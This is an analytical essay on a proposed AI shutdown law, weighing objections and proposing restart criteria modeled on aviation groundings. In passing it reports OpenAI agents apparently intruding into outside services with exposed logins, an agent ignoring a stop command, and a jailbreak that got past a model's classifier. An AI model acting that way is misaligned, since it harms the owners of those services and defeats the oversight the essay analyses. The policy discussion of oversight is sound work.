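Opponents argue that an off-switch gives attackers a target. A Washington Examiner opinion piece warns that the AI Kill Switch Act would create new dangers for critical infrastructure, and calls for testing, security by design and resilience instead. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the bill to a 1993 government encryption chip with built-in access for the authorities. Researchers found a serious flaw in that access within a year. The article also raises concerns about banks, water systems and power grids that come to rely on AI agents.

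The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weak for models that a company hosts itself. As the article concedes, the chip exposed private messages, whereas an AI off-switch affects only whether a service is available. Any company that serves a model over the internet can already cut off its customers, as Anthropic did in June. Under the bill, officials would send an order to the company rather than operate the switch themselves. The objection is much stronger against a remote switch inside equipment that hospitals or power companies own, because the switch would create a new way to access that equipment.

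An attacker might forge a shutdown order. A company that has 90 minutes to comply needs a quick way to confirm that an order is genuine, such as a registered contact at the agency and a second official who must approve every order. Testing and resilience are worth having alongside a shutdown power. A well-tested model can still fail, and a shutdown does less harm to a resilient hospital.

Misuse by governments is a more serious worry. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that the security risks are real but fears that blind trust in the state could put "capricious political appointees" in control of frontier AI. CyberScoop's article objects that the bill gives the federal cybersecurity agency too much discretion, and raises the question of why a foreign government would buy American agents that Washington can have switched off. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* describes the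 June order as cutting Britain off without warning, and adds that Britain's own export law could probably cover AI as well.

The bill's sponsors can reply that the power already exists, and that a statute would at least define it. Lieu says the government needs "clear authority and process". This is a good reason to write a law, though not necessarily this one. A law would limit misuse only if officials had to give written reasons, treat similar models alike, and let the order expire unless they renewed it. Congress would also have to make the new procedure the only way to order an emergency shutdown. Otherwise, officials who couldn't meet its standard could send another export-control letter.

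*Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) describes the California panel's recommendations as sweeping, but the emergency power itself is fairly restrained, since officials may use only the least restrictive measure that works.

False alarms are unavoidable if officials act on small probabilities. If they stop every system that has a 2.8 per cent chance of causing the harm, about 97 of every 100 orders will prove unnecessary, even if the estimates are accurate. The orders may still be worthwhile, as fire drills and evacuations can be, but customers will see mostly disruption. Public fear could lead to more unnecessary orders. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity.

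Narrow, brief shutdowns and fallbacks reduce the harm from false alarms. A government could also compensate customers when an order had no reasonable basis. It should not pay merely because the danger turned out not to be real, since officials who feared having to pay for every false alarm would wait too long to order a shutdown.

A shutdown power may also encourage developers to hide incidents, because a company that reports a problem risks an order that a competitor could avoid by never looking for problems. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says he expects companies to do only the legal minimum, which he calls "a sort of false baseline of safety".

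Neither problem has a complete solution. Regulators could punish concealing an incident much more severely than the incident itself, and let a company that reports early propose how to contain it. They also need sources other than the company. In June the warning came from Amazon, and in July Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Outsiders have their own reasons to want early reports. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the OpenAI agents had also used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services.

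No one can check a company's account of what happened without records. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it admits that it has lost goodwill as a result. A law could require a similar period for every frontier model, so that a careful company would not lose customers to one that kept nothing. The law would also need to strictly limit who could read the data.

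### Who decides on a restart, and on what proof

Aviation has the best-developed practice for returning a stopped system to service. The American regulator grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013, after two battery incidents, and later grounded the 737 MAX. Neither order set a date for the aircraft's return. The regulator let each 787 fly once its operator had modified the battery system by an approved method. It lifted the ban on the 737 MAX only after specifying the corrections, including new software, that every aircraft needed before it could fly again. Pilots also needed new training.

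Fable 5 returned in a similar way, but without published criteria. Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the June order still inconveniences customers.

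A block rate of 99 per cent lets through 1 per cent of attempts, so someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic replies that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99 per cent figure also covers only the technique Amazon had already found, so a regulator should want to see tests by people trying to find new ones.

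Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its current proposal scores four things: how much more a jailbreak lets users do than existing tools do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. Officials could use such a scale to justify an order and to decide when to lift it. The comparison with existing tools is especially useful because it addresses the main dispute in June. But developers shouldn't have the final say on a scale that determines when governments may stop their products.

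The evidence needed depends on the type of failure. If an agent has ignored a command to stop, the company should show that the controls outside the model now work, and should test them enough times to detect rare failures. A system that fails once in 100 attempts has about a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 tests in a row. The company would need 299 consecutive successes to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and only if the tests resemble real use.

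The company should not have the final say on a restart, since it gains from one. The agency that issued the shutdown order is the natural choice, but it may be reluctant to admit that the order was a mistake. A law could reduce this problem by giving the agency a fixed time, perhaps ten days, to answer a request to restart. If the agency refused, it would have to name the test that the system had failed, and the company could appeal. An independent evaluator would run the tests, and the company would pay for them but not choose the evaluator.

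A restart can also happen in stages. In June the version with fewer safeguards came back first, because a small group of known organisations used it and the government could approve them. A hospital's billing agent might return with permission to flag claims but not change them, so the hospital would have far less to undo if something went wrong. The agent could regain full access after a month without errors.

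None of this requires anyone to explain the model's reasoning. The regulator let the 787 fly again without requiring the accident investigation to be finished first. The airlines had to show that they had removed the risk, and an opaque system can pass the same kind of test. If a law required a full explanation before a restart, any system that nobody can explain would stay shut down permanently.
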